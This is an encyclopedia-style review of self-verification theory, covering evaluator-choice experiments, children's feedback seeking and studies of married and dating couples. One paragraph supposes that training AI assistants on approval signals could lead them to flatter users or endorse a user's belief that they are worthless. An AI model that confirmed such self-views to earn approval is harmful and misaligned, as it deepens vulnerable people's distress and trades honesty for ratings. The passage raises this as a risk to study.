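# Self-Verification Theory and the Preference for Confirmation of Negative Self-Views

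## What self-verification theory says

Self-verification theory is the theory in social psychology that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when they think badly of themselves. William B. Swann Jr., a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, set it out in 1983. On this theory, a woman who thinks she is clever wants her colleagues to find her clever, and a man who thinks he is dull will often prefer a colleague who finds him dull, or at least trust that colleague more. Most research has studied cases like the man's, because they contradict the common assumption that everyone wants praise.

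Swann came to self-verification theory while studying, with Mark Snyder, how one person's expectations can lead another to behave as expected. In their experiments, as Swann (1987) recalled in *Identity Negotiation*, people whose partners took them to be hostile became aggressive, and people whose partners took them to be extraverted became sociable. Some participants, though, resisted these labels. They seemed to have their own ideas about who they were, and they worked to make their partners share them. The psychologist Prescott Lecky had proposed in 1945 that people want this kind of agreement, and Swann built his theory on that proposal and on later work along the same lines.

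### Self-views, specific and global

A self-view is a person's belief about themselves. It can be specific ("I am bad at maths") or global ("I am worthless"). Psychologists usually measure global self-views as self-esteem, with questionnaires that ask how much people agree with general statements about their worth.

Specific self-views can differ from global self-esteem. *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?* (Swann, Pelham and Krull, 1989) reports a study in which 486 undergraduates compared themselves with other students of their age on intellectual ability, sports, looks, art and music, and social skills, using a scale from 1 (the bottom 5%) to 10 (the top 5%). They also completed the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, a widely used measure of global self-esteem. Students in the lowest third on self-esteem reported roughly three times as many below-average attributes as those in the highest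 third. But 80% of students with very low self-esteem (the bottom tenth) named at least one positive attribute, and 65% of those with very high self-esteem named at least one negative one. The five ratings also correlated only weakly with each other, at about .2 in both the low and high self-esteem groups. The sample was not clinical, so "very low" means low relative to other American students. The result still matters for the theory because Swann and colleagues thought people try to confirm the specific self-view that an evaluation touches, rather than their overall self-esteem. On this account, a confident person who knows she cannot sing should want others to know it too.

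People also differ in how certain they are of their self-views. Swann described a 1984 experiment with Robin Ely in which interviewers met people who were either sure or unsure how extraverted they were. The researchers had given every interviewer a wrong expectation about the person, and the interviewers asked leading questions, such as whether the person liked lively parties. People who were unsure of themselves tended to give the answers the interviewer expected, provided the interviewer was confident. People who were sure of themselves resisted, and the interviewers eventually changed their minds. Swann's explanation is that the more certain people are of a self-view, the more they rely on it and the harder they defend it. His theory is therefore about firmly held self-views, and doesn't cover someone who wonders on a bad afternoon whether she is stupid.

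### Why anyone would want a low opinion confirmed

Self-verification theory holds that children gradually form their self-views by watching how others treat them, noticing their own behavior, and comparing their performance with other people's. Ashokkumar and Swann write in *The Saboteur Within* that a child whose family mistreats her may conclude that she is at the bottom of the social hierarchy.

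Once people have formed a self-view, they use it to predict how others will treat them and to decide how to act. A person who thinks he is intelligent expects others to notice his insights and takes up work that calls for intelligence. A person who thinks he is unlikable expects a cool reception and plans for it. Over the years, many expectations and habits come to depend on the self-view, so giving it up would mean revising all of them. Swann concluded that people try to keep their self-views stable. Since other people's reactions helped to form those self-views, one way to keep them stable is to keep getting the same reactions.

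This argument applies equally to flattering and unflattering self-views. A child who has learned that adults find her a nuisance can predict their behavior as well as a child who has learned that they find her charming. This is how Swann gets from an ordinary wish for a predictable world to the odd conclusion that people with negative self-views seek criticism.

One objection is that a belief is useful for prediction only if it is true, so a person who wrongly expects rejection would do better to find out. Swann replies that changing a central self-view is disruptive because so much depends on it. He adds that people tend to find evidence that fits their beliefs more informative than evidence that does not. In one of his studies with Stephen Read, participants said they could learn more about themselves from feedback that matched their self-views. Critics have argued, however, that if people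 simply find matching feedback more believable, they may not *want* it in any strong sense.

Swann gave two separate reasons why people want their self-views confirmed. One, which he called epistemic, is that people want to feel that they know themselves. Swann and colleagues compared stable self-views to the rudder of a ship. Feedback that fits these views makes people more confident that they can handle social life, while feedback that clashes makes them afraid that they may not know themselves. Ashokkumar and Swann illustrate the point with a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who, after years of heavy drinking, had such severe memory loss that he forgot who he was. He did not know how to act toward people and could not keep up relationships. The case shows why self-knowledge matters, but losing one's whole identity is far more extreme than receiving one surprising compliment, so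 it does not show that a compliment threatens self-knowledge.

The other reason is pragmatic: people want their interactions with others to be predictable. People usually honor the identities that others claim, but problems arise when they see someone differently from the identity that person claims. If a man knows he isn't good with numbers but his colleagues think he is, they will put him in charge of the budget. If they think too little of him, they will patronize him. He avoids both problems when their expectations of him are accurate, including about his weaknesses.

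The epistemic reason should apply even when the evaluator is a machine or a stranger the person will never meet, whereas the pragmatic reason requires some prospect of further dealings. Researchers can use this difference to separate the two, and in one of their 1989 studies Swann and colleagues used a supposed personality-analyzing computer as the source of feedback. Outside the laboratory the two reasons mostly operate together, and Swann has not always distinguished them in the same way. In 1987 he also classified the wish to avoid situations in which one would fail as pragmatic, though it has little to do with other people's expectations.

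### Self-enhancement, the rival motive

The main competitor of self-verification is self-enhancement, which means seeking, preferring or enjoying favorable evaluations regardless of one's self-views. Swann and colleagues called it one of the oldest ideas in psychology and distinguished two versions. In the simple version, everyone wants praise about equally. In the compensatory version, people with low self-views should crave praise more than others do because they get little of it. Swann and colleagues judged that the research supported the simple version and gave little support to the compensatory one.

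In Swann's account, people with negative self-views still want praise. Swann and colleagues noted that they feel just as bad after unfavorable feedback as people with positive self-views do, which would be hard to explain if they did not care about praise. In *The self and identity negotiation*, Swann (2005) described them as torn, not masochistic. Ashokkumar and Swann suggested why the wish for praise and the wish for self-verification might arise at different moments. A person need only recognize praise to like it, but finding an evaluation self-verifying also requires comparing it with a self-view, which takes time and attention. Someone may therefore enjoy a compliment for a moment and then begin to doubt it.

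For people with positive self-views, the desire for praise and the desire for confirmation lead to the same preference. A man who thinks he is organized will want others to call him organized, both because it is pleasant and because it matches his view of himself. A man who thinks he is disorganized would enjoy being called organized but would find the opposite more accurate, so his reactions, unlike the first man's, can show which motive is stronger. The motives can also conflict when praise exceeds a positive self-view. Swann notes in his encyclopedia entry *Self-Verification* that people with moderately positive self-views withdraw from spouses who rate them exceptionally highly.

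### Main effect and interaction

To compare self-enhancement with self-verification, researchers usually take people with positive and negative self-views, give some in each group favorable feedback and others unfavorable feedback, and measure their reactions. Self-enhancement appears as a main effect of feedback, meaning people on average rate favorable feedback higher than unfavorable feedback. Self-verification appears as an interaction between feedback and self-view, meaning the size of that preference depends on how people see themselves.

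The following ratings are invented. They show how much people might like an evaluation on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Favorable feedback | Unfavorable feedback | Preference for praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive self-view | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Negative self-view | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Both groups prefer praise, and the main effect is 4 points (8 minus 4). There is also an interaction, because the preference is 6 points in one group and only 2 in the other. An interaction can therefore occur even if people with low self-esteem prefer praise, as long as their preference is weaker than other people's. The common summary of the theory, that they prefer criticism, is a stronger claim.

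Each rating in the table starts from the overall average of 6, then adds 2 if the feedback is favorable or subtracts 2 if it is unfavorable, and adds 1 if it matches the self-view or subtracts 1 if it does not. For example, praise that does not match the self-view gets 6 + 2 − 1 = 7. In this invented example, self-enhancement has twice the effect of self-verification.

If the weights are swapped, so that favorability counts for 1 point and a match for 2, people with negative self-views rate praise 5 and criticism 7, so they prefer criticism. People with positive self-views still rate praise 9 and criticism 3. In general, if E is the weight of favorability and V the weight of a match, the rating of praise minus the rating of criticism is 2(E + V) among people with positive self-views and 2(E − V) among people with negative ones. Researchers who study only people with positive self-views can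 therefore estimate the sum of the two weights, but not each weight separately.

This matters for a familiar criticism that self-verification is rare and confined to people with very low opinions of themselves, since hundreds of studies have found that people prefer praise. Swann's answer in the encyclopedia entry was that most people have fairly positive self-views, so their liking for praise may also be a liking for confirmation. The invented numbers support this. If nine people in ten have positive self-views, the average preference for praise is 5.6 points where self-enhancement is stronger and 5.2 points where self-verification is stronger, a difference that a study of unselected participants could hardly detect. Studies of this kind therefore cannot settle whether self-verification is common or rare.

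An interaction like the one in the table could also arise if people with negative self-views reacted less strongly to all feedback, good or bad. They would then give 7 and 5 where others give 9 and 3. Weaker reactions could not produce the reversed pattern of 5 and 7, which is why experiments in which people choose an unfavorable evaluator over a favorable one are so important in this literature.

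The result also depends on what people rate. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, reviewed the studies that set the two motives against each other. According to Seih et al.'s (2013) summary of that review, people's feelings about an evaluation followed self-enhancement, so even people with negative self-views felt better after praise. Their cognitive reactions, such as judgments of how accurate the evaluation was, followed self-verification.

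### Four replies to "I am worthless"

Suppose a friend says, "I am worthless," a global belief they have held for years. There are at least four ways to reply.

One could agree with the belief. Few people would answer "yes, you are", but agreement can be gentler, as in "It does sound as though you've let everybody down." This reply matches the friend's self-view, so under Swann's theory the friend should find it credible, and may feel that the speaker sees them clearly, although it hurts.

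One could acknowledge the feeling by telling the friend that the emotion is understandable without agreeing with the belief behind it, as in "After the month you've had, I can see why you feel so low." This reply contains no judgment of the friend's worth, so it fits neither column of the table. In practice, acknowledging the feeling can easily become endorsing the belief. For example, "I'd feel worthless too, if I'd done that" is sympathetic, but it also grants that the deed was as bad as the friend thinks.

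Reassurance contradicts a friend's low opinion of themselves with praise or comfort, such as "That's not true, you're a wonderful person." Most people would say something like this, and self-enhancement suggests that the friend will welcome it. Self-verification suggests that a friend who is certain of the low opinion will discount the reassurance, and may conclude that the speaker does not really know them.

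Finally, one could examine the evidence by asking, "What happened that made you think so? Is there anything that doesn't fit?" The speaker then treats the belief as a claim that could be wrong, without saying in advance that it is. The questions also move the conversation from the global self-view to specific ones, where there is usually a strength to find, judging by the students with very low self-esteem who could still name one. Some answers may be unflattering. The friend may really have behaved badly last week, and saying so is different from agreeing that they are worthless.

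Real replies mix confirmation with praise. Ashokkumar and Swann suggest granting that the person may have some negative qualities, saying that these do not matter to the speaker, and then encouraging the person to see their strengths. This concedes a little of the negative belief to make the praise easier to accept. They offer the approach as a potential solution, but the experiments they cite in support tested ways of getting people to think differently about a past success or a partner's compliment, not the approach itself.

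Companies train AI assistants partly on signals of approval, such as ratings comparing two answers, thumbs-up clicks or return visits. If people with negative self-views approve of replies that match those views, this training could teach an assistant to endorse "I am worthless" for the same reason it could teach an assistant to flatter.

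## Experiments on choosing an unfavorable evaluator

The most direct test of self-verification theory lets people choose between meeting someone who thinks well of them and someone who does not. Researchers give a large group of students a questionnaire about their self-views and invite back those with very high or very low scores. Each returning student supplies some information about herself. The researchers tell her that two strangers have read it and written down their impressions, but the researchers wrote both evaluations themselves. One is favorable (she seems confident and at ease with people) and the other is unfavorable (she seems unsure of herself and awkward). She reads both and says which evaluator she would rather meet.

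If self-enhancement were the only motive, nearly everyone would choose the favorable evaluator. Someone with a negative self-view will choose the unfavorable evaluator only if V, the weight they give to a match with their self-view, is larger than E, the weight they give to favorability. The choice shows which weight is larger but not by how much, since someone who slightly prefers the unfavorable evaluator makes the same choice as someone who strongly does.

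Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler ran the best-known version in 1992. Swann reports in *The Trouble with Change* (1997) that people with positive self-views preferred the favorable evaluator and people with negative self-views preferred the unfavorable one. According to Swann, men and women show the preference equally across such experiments, and it appears for self-views about particular qualities, such as intelligence or sociability, as well as for self-esteem.

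To find out why people chose as they did, the researchers recorded participants thinking aloud as they decided. One participant with low self-esteem liked the favorable evaluation but doubted it was correct, and chose the other evaluator because that person "seems to know more about me." In *Feedback Seeking in Children and Adolescents* (2003), Cassidy, Ziv and colleagues treat the recordings as support for both of Swann's reasons, the epistemic and the pragmatic. The recordings are also evidence against masochism, since a masochist would not have regretted passing up the praise. They are weaker evidence about motive, because people can report only the thoughts they notice and are willing to tell an experimenter. Also, "seems to know more about me" is a judgment of accuracy, which a person could make without wanting the criticism.

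People with negative self-views might also want to meet neither evaluator, and pick the critic only as the less alarming of the two. Swann, Wenzlaff and Tafarodi addressed this in another 1992 study, on depression, by letting participants choose a different experiment instead. Swann reports that people still preferred the evaluator who saw them as they saw themselves. A wish to win over a critic doesn't explain the results either, because people with positive self-views would presumably have it too, and they chose the admirer.

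### Reading, remembering and asking

Meeting a stranger involves more than hearing an opinion, but the same pattern appears when no meeting is involved. Swann and Stephen Read published two sets of experiments on this in 1981. In one, which Swann describes, participants who saw themselves as likable or dislikable learned that another person had evaluated them, and the researchers led some to expect a favorable evaluation and others an unfavorable one. The researchers then timed them as they read statements vague enough to fit anybody. Those who thought themselves likable read for longer when they expected praise, and those who thought themselves dislikable when they expected criticism. Worry alone would not explain this, since it should also have made the likable group read for longer when they expected criticism.

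In another experiment, participants listened to someone make positive and negative statements about them and, after a short delay, recalled as many as they could. Those who saw themselves as likable remembered more of the positive statements, and those who saw themselves as dislikable remembered more of the negative ones. The difference was largest when participants had expected the statements to fit their self-views. Recall is weaker evidence of a preference for confirmation than reading time, because people generally find it easier to remember what fits their beliefs, even when they had no wish to hear it.

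Swann and Read also found that both men and women sought feedback that matched their self-views, including neutral ones, and that some spent their own money to get it. In a later experiment by Swann, Krull and Predmore, people kept seeking such feedback even when they had reason to think it would make them depressed. A person who merely found criticism believable would have little reason to spend money or risk feeling depressed to hear it, unless they thought it useful.

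### Correcting an evaluation that does not fit

People who want to be seen accurately should try to correct mistaken impressions. Swann and Read told some participants that the person they were about to meet liked them, told others that the person disliked them, and told the rest nothing about the person's opinion. Participants who thought themselves likable drew the warmest reactions when they believed the other person disliked them, and those who thought themselves dislikable drew the coldest reactions when they believed the other person liked them. Swann takes this as evidence that people work hardest to confirm their self-views when they suspect someone has misread them. But a shy person who thinks her partner expects too much might also grow tense and come across badly without meaning to, and this result alone does not distinguish between the two explanations.

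Swann and Craig Hill found a more deliberate kind of resistance in 1982. Their participants played a game with a confederate, an actor posing as another participant, in which the two took turns as the dominant "leader" and the submissive "assistant". During a break, the experimenter asked them to decide who would lead next, and the confederate remarked that the participant seemed either dominant or submissive. Participants who agreed with the description mostly let it pass, while those who disagreed resisted it strongly. Those who thought of themselves as dominant became more forceful when called submissive, and those who thought of themselves as submissive became more submissive when called dominant. Being called dominant is not plainly a compliment, so a wish for praise does not easily explain why both groups objected.

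In the second part of the experiment, Swann and Hill let only some participants respond to the confederate. Afterward everyone rated their own dominance again. Swann reports that people who could respond changed their self-ratings little compared with those who could not. He concluded that many laboratory studies had seemed to show that self-views change easily because the experimenters had typically given people surprising feedback and then denied them any chance to dispute it, something friends and colleagues seldom do.

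Another experiment by Swann and Hill, from 1986, suggests how a mismatch might set off this resistance. Participants who saw themselves as emotional or unemotional received a "diagnosis", supposedly from a student clinician, that agreed or disagreed with their own view. A control group received no diagnosis. In a different room, for what seemed to be a separate study, participants then judged whether various adjectives described them while the experimenter secretly timed their answers. People whose diagnosis had contradicted their self-view answered faster than the others, but only for adjectives about emotion. The contradiction had apparently brought that self-view to mind, where it could guide their later behavior.

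### Children and adolescents

If people learn their self-views in childhood, the preference for matching feedback should appear as they grow up. Cassidy and colleagues looked for it in 132 seventh-graders, about 12 years old, in a small Pennsylvania town. The children filled in questionnaires about themselves and were told that students at another school would read the unnamed questionnaires and answer questions about each child. On a later visit, each child saw six of these questions on a topic and chose three whose answers they wanted to read. Three of the six were likely to draw favorable answers, such as why this person should have great confidence in their ability to do well in school, and three were likely to draw unfavorable ones, such as why this person might get a poor report card. The researchers used these choices as their data. At the school principals' request, all the answers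 the children eventually read were positive.

For each area, the researchers then compared the fifth of the children who rated themselves highest with the fifth who rated themselves lowest. The table gives the average number of good-news questions children in each group chose, out of three. A child choosing at random would average 1.5.

| Area | Highest fifth | Lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 2.03 | 1.13 |
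| Athletics | 2.04 | 1.29 |
| Arts and crafts | 2.21 | 1.43 |
| Social acceptance | 2.42 | 1.73 |
| Physical appearance | 2.32 | 1.28 |
| Global self-worth | 2.27 | 1.37 |

The gap between the groups is large in every row. Averaged over the five specific areas, the children with high self-ratings chose good news 73% of the time and the children with low self-ratings 46%. But the lowest fifth asked for significantly less good news than chance only for schoolwork. In the other rows their choices did not differ reliably from chance, so they resemble people for whom E and V are about equal. For social acceptance they leaned slightly toward good news, perhaps because their self-ratings there were not very low, averaging 2.29 on a scale from 1 to 4.

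Cassidy and colleagues got a clearer reversal by comparing each child's choices in different areas. Of the 54 children who rated themselves very low in some area, 46 rated themselves high in another. These 46 chose an average of 2.02 good-news questions about their best area, which is more than chance, and 1.17 about their worst, which is less. A gloomy or modest child would ask for bad news about everything, so temperament cannot explain this difference. Usefulness might explain it, because a child who expects a poor report card has a practical reason to read why a stranger expects one too, and a child who is doing well does not.

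A second study, of 293 eleventh-graders near Washington, D.C., focused on global self-worth, depression and close relationships. Across both studies, students with positive self-views sought more favorable feedback than expected by chance, while students with negative self-views did not and sometimes sought less. Results from the younger children suggest that the preference may begin with how secure they feel with their mothers. Those who felt secure sought slightly more favorable feedback about their worth, and a statistical analysis attributed this to their higher self-worth. Since the researchers measured security and self-worth at the same time, the analysis cannot show which came first.

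Pre-adolescents in another experiment did not behave as the theory predicts. The researchers told children with high and low self-esteem that their peers had judged them favorably or unfavorably, then measured how long the children spent reading favorable and unfavorable comments during five minutes. After an unfavorable judgment, children with low self-esteem divided their time about equally. After a favorable one, they spent most of it on the favorable comments, as children with high self-esteem did. By contrast, Swann and Read's adults drew colder reactions when they thought someone liked them. Age could explain the difference if children hold their self-views less firmly than adults do. But testing that explanation requires measuring how certain each child is of their self-views, since otherwise researchers could attribute any failed prediction to uncertainty.

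### Independent work and replication

In 1997 Swann wrote that more than a dozen replications in different laboratories had left little doubt that people with negative self-views seek unfavorable feedback and partners. He cited five papers as examples, four of which he wrote or co-wrote. The fifth, by the sociologists Dawn Robinson and Lynn Smith-Lovin (1992), was based on affect control theory, which holds that people act to keep events consistent with the meanings they attach to their identities. This paper is stronger evidence than another experiment from Swann's own group would be, because it came from a separate school of research that made a similar prediction and, by Swann's account, found a similar result.

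Some supporting evidence is older than the theory. In 1972 Jeanne Marecek and David Mettee told people with low self-esteem that they had succeeded at a task. Afterward, those who were unsure of their low opinion of themselves tried to do well, but those who were sure of it did not. Swann supposes that the second group performed poorly on purpose because success threatened their beliefs about themselves. Discouragement or fear of raised expectations could also have held them back, so the experiment is better evidence that certainty matters than that people act to protect their negative self-views.

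Little evidence on this choice has been published since 2015. *Says Who?* (Szumowska, 2021), a conference talk by a psychologist at Jagiellonian University, described experiments in which people preferred feedback that matched their self-views because they found it more credible. The published summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and the experiments focused more on why people have this preference than on whether they have it. Swann's own group has mostly turned to other questions. Swann Lab's *Publications* (2016), which the lab has extended to 2026, lists mostly recent work on identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group, and no title since 2015 indicates a repeat of the evaluator-choice experiments.

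There does not seem to be a large, preregistered replication of the 1992 experiment. The main experiments date from 1981 to 1992, before psychologists found that many well-known results from small samples did not hold up. Independent results mostly agree with the original findings, at least for adults, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

### What a choice between two summaries shows

Most participants in these experiments were students. They read evaluations by strangers, usually made a single choice, and expected at most a short conversation afterward. The groups with negative self-views were small because researchers had to draw them from the lowest scorers in a larger sample. In Cassidy and colleagues' study of seventh-graders, the lowest fifth in each area contained between 24 and 30 children. In a group that small, if 15 out of 25 people chose the critic, the true share could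 plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, which is consistent with either a mild preference for the admirer or a strong one for the critic.

Comparing only the extremes also makes the link between self-views and choices look stronger than it is among people in general. In the same study, the highest and lowest fifths on global self-worth differed by about one standard deviation in how much good news they sought. Across the whole sample, the standardized coefficient linking self-worth to these choices was .39, so self-worth accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in children's choices. That is a respectable figure for psychology, but most of the variation was due to other causes.

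Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to choose between two written summaries of their character. Their friends mix praise with criticism, and they can change the subject. Choosing a critic for one conversation with a stranger also carries little rejection risk, meaning how likely it seems that an unfavorable evaluation will end the relationship. A low opinion from a friend or employer may lead to the loss of the friendship or job. The experiments therefore show that some people will choose criticism over praise when both are available and little depends on the choice, but not how often people seek criticism in everyday life. Swann thought that most self-verification takes no effort, because people spend most of their time with others who already see them in a familiar way. He thought they work at it mainly after a surprise or before a big decision.

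In a field study, Swann and Brett Pelham found that college students wanted to change roommates if their roommates saw them much more or much less favorably than they saw themselves. In related work, Pelham and Swann found a correlation of .65 between how favorably people wanted their friends to see them and how favorably their friends did. But this correlation may exist simply because the friends saw them accurately. An untidy student who knows he is untidy will tend to have friends who know it too, whether or not he chose them for that reason.

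Studies that follow people over time offer better evidence. Swann describes a semester-long study with Sarah McNulty in which students changed their roommates' opinions to match their self-views more than they changed their self-views to match the roommates' first impressions. Swann, Laurie Milton and Jeffrey Polzer found the same among business students in study groups. Students whose groups came to see them as they saw themselves felt more connected to the group and did better on creative tasks, even when the shared view was unflattering. But roommates and teammates also get to know a student over time, so their opinions may have shifted partly because they became more accurate.

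Schroeder, Josephs and Swann combined a measure of self-esteem with records of 7,758 students' jobs and pay between 1994 and 1999. After about two years in a job, people with high self-esteem were more likely to stay if their pay was rising, while people with low self-esteem were more likely to leave if it was. Swann thinks a raise from an employer who ought to know better felt wrong to them. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for how able the students thought they were, so it is less likely that the low self-esteem group left because they could not do the work. But a raise often brings new duties, longer hours or a new manager, and any of these could drive out someone with little confidence. The study is also missing from the lab's publication list, so it may never have appeared in a journal, and it needs to be replicated independently before anyone relies on it.

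## Partners and marriages of people with negative self-views

A spouse's opinion is harder to avoid than a stranger's, and people may live with it for decades. If people with negative self-views also want those views confirmed outside the laboratory, this should affect whom they marry and how attached they feel to their spouse.

Swann, Hixon and De La Ronde (1992), in *Embracing the Bitter "Truth"*, tested self-verification theory with married people. They compared each person's self-view, the spouse's view of that person, and the person's commitment to the marriage. The questionnaire covered fairly concrete qualities, such as looks, athletic ability and musical ability. According to *The Benefits of Positive Illusions* (Murray, Holmes and Griffin, 1996), people rated both themselves and their partners on the same 10-point scale that undergraduates used in Swann's 1989 study.

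People with positive self-views were more committed if their spouse had a high opinion of them, while people with negative self-views were more committed if their spouse had a low opinion of them. This full reversal means that V (the weight of a match) was larger than E (the weight of favorability) for commitment in these marriages.

A man can be committed to a wife who finds him dull and still wish she didn't. The study found that people with negative self-views were more committed to critical spouses than to admiring ones. A husband's doubt that anyone else would have him would not explain this difference, because it should make him at least as committed to an admiring wife. Swann's explanation is that people feel they can predict a spouse who sees them as they see themselves. Another possibility is that a man who thinks badly of himself very much wants an admiring wife's good opinion,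 but expects her to find him out eventually and holds back to protect himself.

### Dating and marriage

Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon (1994) compared married and dating couples in *Authenticity and Positivity Strivings in Marriage and Courtship*. Married people felt closest to spouses who confirmed their self-views, while dating people felt closest to partners who thought well of them, whatever they thought of themselves. According to Swann's 1997 summary, married people became less intimate with spouses who saw them either more or less favorably than they saw themselves.

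One explanation for the difference between dating and married couples is that people who are dating are still deciding whether to stay together, so a partner's poor opinion may mean that the relationship is about to end. Married people have already promised to stay together, and because they run a household together, each has a practical reason to want the other's expectations to be accurate. Kwang and Swann, who pooled the effect sizes of studies like these, also connected the difference to the risk of rejection.

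But dating and married people differ in other ways. Murray and her co-workers' dating participants had an average age of 19.5 and had been together for 19 months, whereas their mostly married couples had an average age of 30.5 and had been together for six and a half years. Married couples are also the dating couples that lasted. If people tend to break up with partners who misjudge them, married couples will include fewer such partners, and those who remain may be unusual. Comparing the two groups at one time therefore cannot show that getting married changes what people want.

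In an experiment with 103 couples, researchers gave people feedback that supposedly came from comparing their self-ratings with their partner's ratings of them. They told some people, chosen at random, that their partner saw them as they saw themselves, and told the others that their partner saw them more favorably. Among people with negative self-ratings who received confirming feedback, those in longer relationships felt more strongly that their partners saw the best in them. Among those who received flattering feedback, people in shorter relationships felt this more strongly. People with negative self-ratings also reported more intimacy after confirming feedback if their relationship was long.

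Because the feedback was random, this result cannot be due to more contented couples knowing each other better. The length of the relationship was not random, so the difference could be due to time itself or to the kind of couple who stay together. Confirmation and praise may also overlap in long relationships, where being told that a partner knows one's faults can feel like a compliment because the partner has stayed anyway.

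### Idealizing a partner

Murray and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about marriage. They recruited 98 dating couples and 82 couples they called married, although 11 of these were engaged and 11 lived together unmarried. Most of the married sample were visitors to a science museum in Toronto. Both members of each couple rated themselves, their partner, their ideal partner and the typical partner from 1 to 9 on 21 qualities, including patience, warmth, moodiness and wit. They also rated their satisfaction with the relationship.

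Nobody can measure exactly how patient a person is, so the researchers used each person's self-rating as the standard. If a wife thought her husband was more patient than he thought he was, they counted the difference as her illusion. People tended to rate their partners more favorably than the partners rated themselves. Married people rated their partners 6.51 on average, while the partners rated themselves 6.24. Dating women also rated their boyfriends higher than the boyfriends rated themselves, but dating men's ratings of their girlfriends were about the same as the women's own.

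The word "illusion" is questionable for people with negative self-views. A wife who thinks better of her husband than he does may be seeing him accurately while he underestimates himself. Murray and colleagues recognized this possibility, but replied that people's impressions of their partners depended partly on their own ideals and self-images, which would be odd if they were judging impartially. In the married sample, people's ratings of their partners matched their own self-ratings about as closely as they matched the partners' self-ratings. A spouse's low opinion of someone may therefore reflect the spouse's self-image as much as that person's faults.

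People were happier when they idealized their partner and when their partner idealized them. To test self-verification directly, the researchers asked whether satisfaction depended on how favorably the partner saw a person and on whether that opinion matched the person's self-view. The table gives the standardized coefficients for each. Self-verification predicts positive numbers in the last column.

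| Whose satisfaction | Partner's favorable opinion | Match with self-view |
|---|---|---|
| Married men | .30 | .05 |
| Married women | .38 | −.02 |
| Dating men | .31 | −.11 |
| Dating women | .18 | −.27 |

The only reliable number in the last column is the one for dating women, and its sign is the opposite of what the theory predicts. That result disappeared when the researchers excluded one extremely unhappy woman. When they divided participants into groups with low, medium and high self-esteem, a partner's good opinion was associated with greater satisfaction in every group.

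Murray and colleagues suggested that confirmation might matter more for public, checkable qualities than for vague ones like warmth. A clumsy woman will get little pleasure from being called athletic, but if she worries that shyness makes her seem cold, she may be glad to hear that she is warm. However, even for intelligence, sociability and wit, they found that married people showed no preference for a partner's opinion that matched their own. When some of the dating participants completed the questionnaire that Swann and his co-workers had used in 1992, they too were happier with partners who idealized them. This result does little to settle the disagreement, because Swann also expects dating people to prefer praise. Giving his questionnaire to the married couples would have been a more useful comparison.

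Swann's studies also asked about commitment and intimacy, while Murray's asked about satisfaction. If praise pleases nearly everybody while confirmation makes people feel settled, praise should have its greatest advantage on measures of satisfaction. Murray's married participants also thought rather well of themselves. Their self-esteem averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4, at least two standard deviations above the midpoint. "Low self-esteem" in this sample therefore mostly meant mild approval of oneself, and the study provides little evidence about marriages in which one partner feels worthless.

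### Loving someone and knowing their faults

Praise and confirmation conflict less if they concern different things. A husband can have high global regard for his wife, meaning he thinks she is a wonderful person overall, and still believe she is hopeless at directions. Lisa Neff and Benjamin Karney studied this combination among newlyweds in *To Know You Is to Love You* (2005). Most of the couples thought very highly of each other overall, but they varied in how accurately they saw each other's specific qualities. Wives who were more accurate gave their husbands better support, felt more in control of their marriages and were less likely to divorce. The study found no such pattern for husbands' accuracy.

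Someone can idealize a spouse and still agree with them about their relative strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a woman rates herself 4 for patience, 6 for kindness and 8 for wit, and her husband rates her 5, 7 and 9. He rates her higher than she rates herself on every trait, but their ratings have a correlation of 1 across the three traits because each of his is exactly one point higher.

Murray and colleagues calculated this correlation for each couple. It averaged about .4 among the married couples, with some couples agreeing almost perfectly and others disagreeing about nearly everything. It was unrelated to satisfaction, with no correlation between the two larger than .12 in either direction. Only 75 married couples completed every measure, so a correlation had to reach about .23 to be statistically significant, and a small benefit could easily have gone undetected. Accuracy might also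 help a marriage last without making it more pleasant at any given time, which would fit Neff and Karney's finding about divorce.

Lackenbauer et al. note that studies have linked positively biased views of a partner to happier and longer relationships, and accurate views to healthier ones. People also say they want their partners to see them charitably and to be honest.

Too favorable an opinion might also do harm. Researchers usually cite *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2005), by the sociologists Peter Burke and Michael Harrod, for the finding that being overrated by a new spouse, like being underrated, is associated with distress and a greater chance of separation. This agrees with Swann's finding about intimacy but is hard to reconcile with Murray's finding that more idealization was generally better. The results may conflict partly because the groups measured mismatches differently. Murray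 and colleagues argued against simply subtracting a person's self-rating from the partner's rating, since the difference can correlate with satisfaction when only one of the two ratings does. They showed that replacing the self-ratings with random numbers could still produce a large correlation.

Love combined with an accurate view of a partner's faults works best for people who have particular faults but feel all right about themselves overall. Its benefit to someone whose negative self-view is global is less clear. If a man believes he is worthless, his wife's global regard contradicts that belief, however well she knows his weaknesses. Swann noted in 1997 that some therapy patients seemed to want others to confirm their specific shortcomings and still accept them in general, although he thought their remarks could be read another way. If most people with low self-esteem want this, their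 preference is much less strange than a wish for contempt would be.

### Choosing a critical spouse or coming to agree with one

If a woman and her husband both rate her intelligence near the bottom of the scale, a questionnaire given once cannot show why. She may have married him because he saw her that way, or persuaded him over the years by giving in whenever they argued. She may have thought herself clever when they married and lost that belief after ten years of hearing otherwise. Or she may really find intellectual work difficult, and both of them know it. Only the first two explanations involve any effort to have a self-view confirmed.

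The link with commitment has a similar problem. Committed couples may spend more time together and talk more openly, and so come to agree about each other's strengths and weaknesses. Commitment would then produce the agreement, and measuring both at one time would show the same pattern that Swann and his co-workers found. Murray and colleagues acknowledged the same problem in their own findings, since happiness may lead people to idealize their partners.

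There are good reasons to think that spouses change each other. *The Part of Me That You Bring Out*, a paper on how partners help or hinder each other in becoming the people they would like to be, builds on the older idea that people develop their dispositions and skills through close relationships. Swann's own theory holds that children learn their self-views from how others treat them, and it doesn't rule out the same process in marriage. His main evidence that self-views resist other people's opinions comes from roommates, whose opinions of each other changed more than their self-views did. But a semester with a roommate is shorter than most marriages, and a roommate's opinion usually matters less to a student than a spouse's would.

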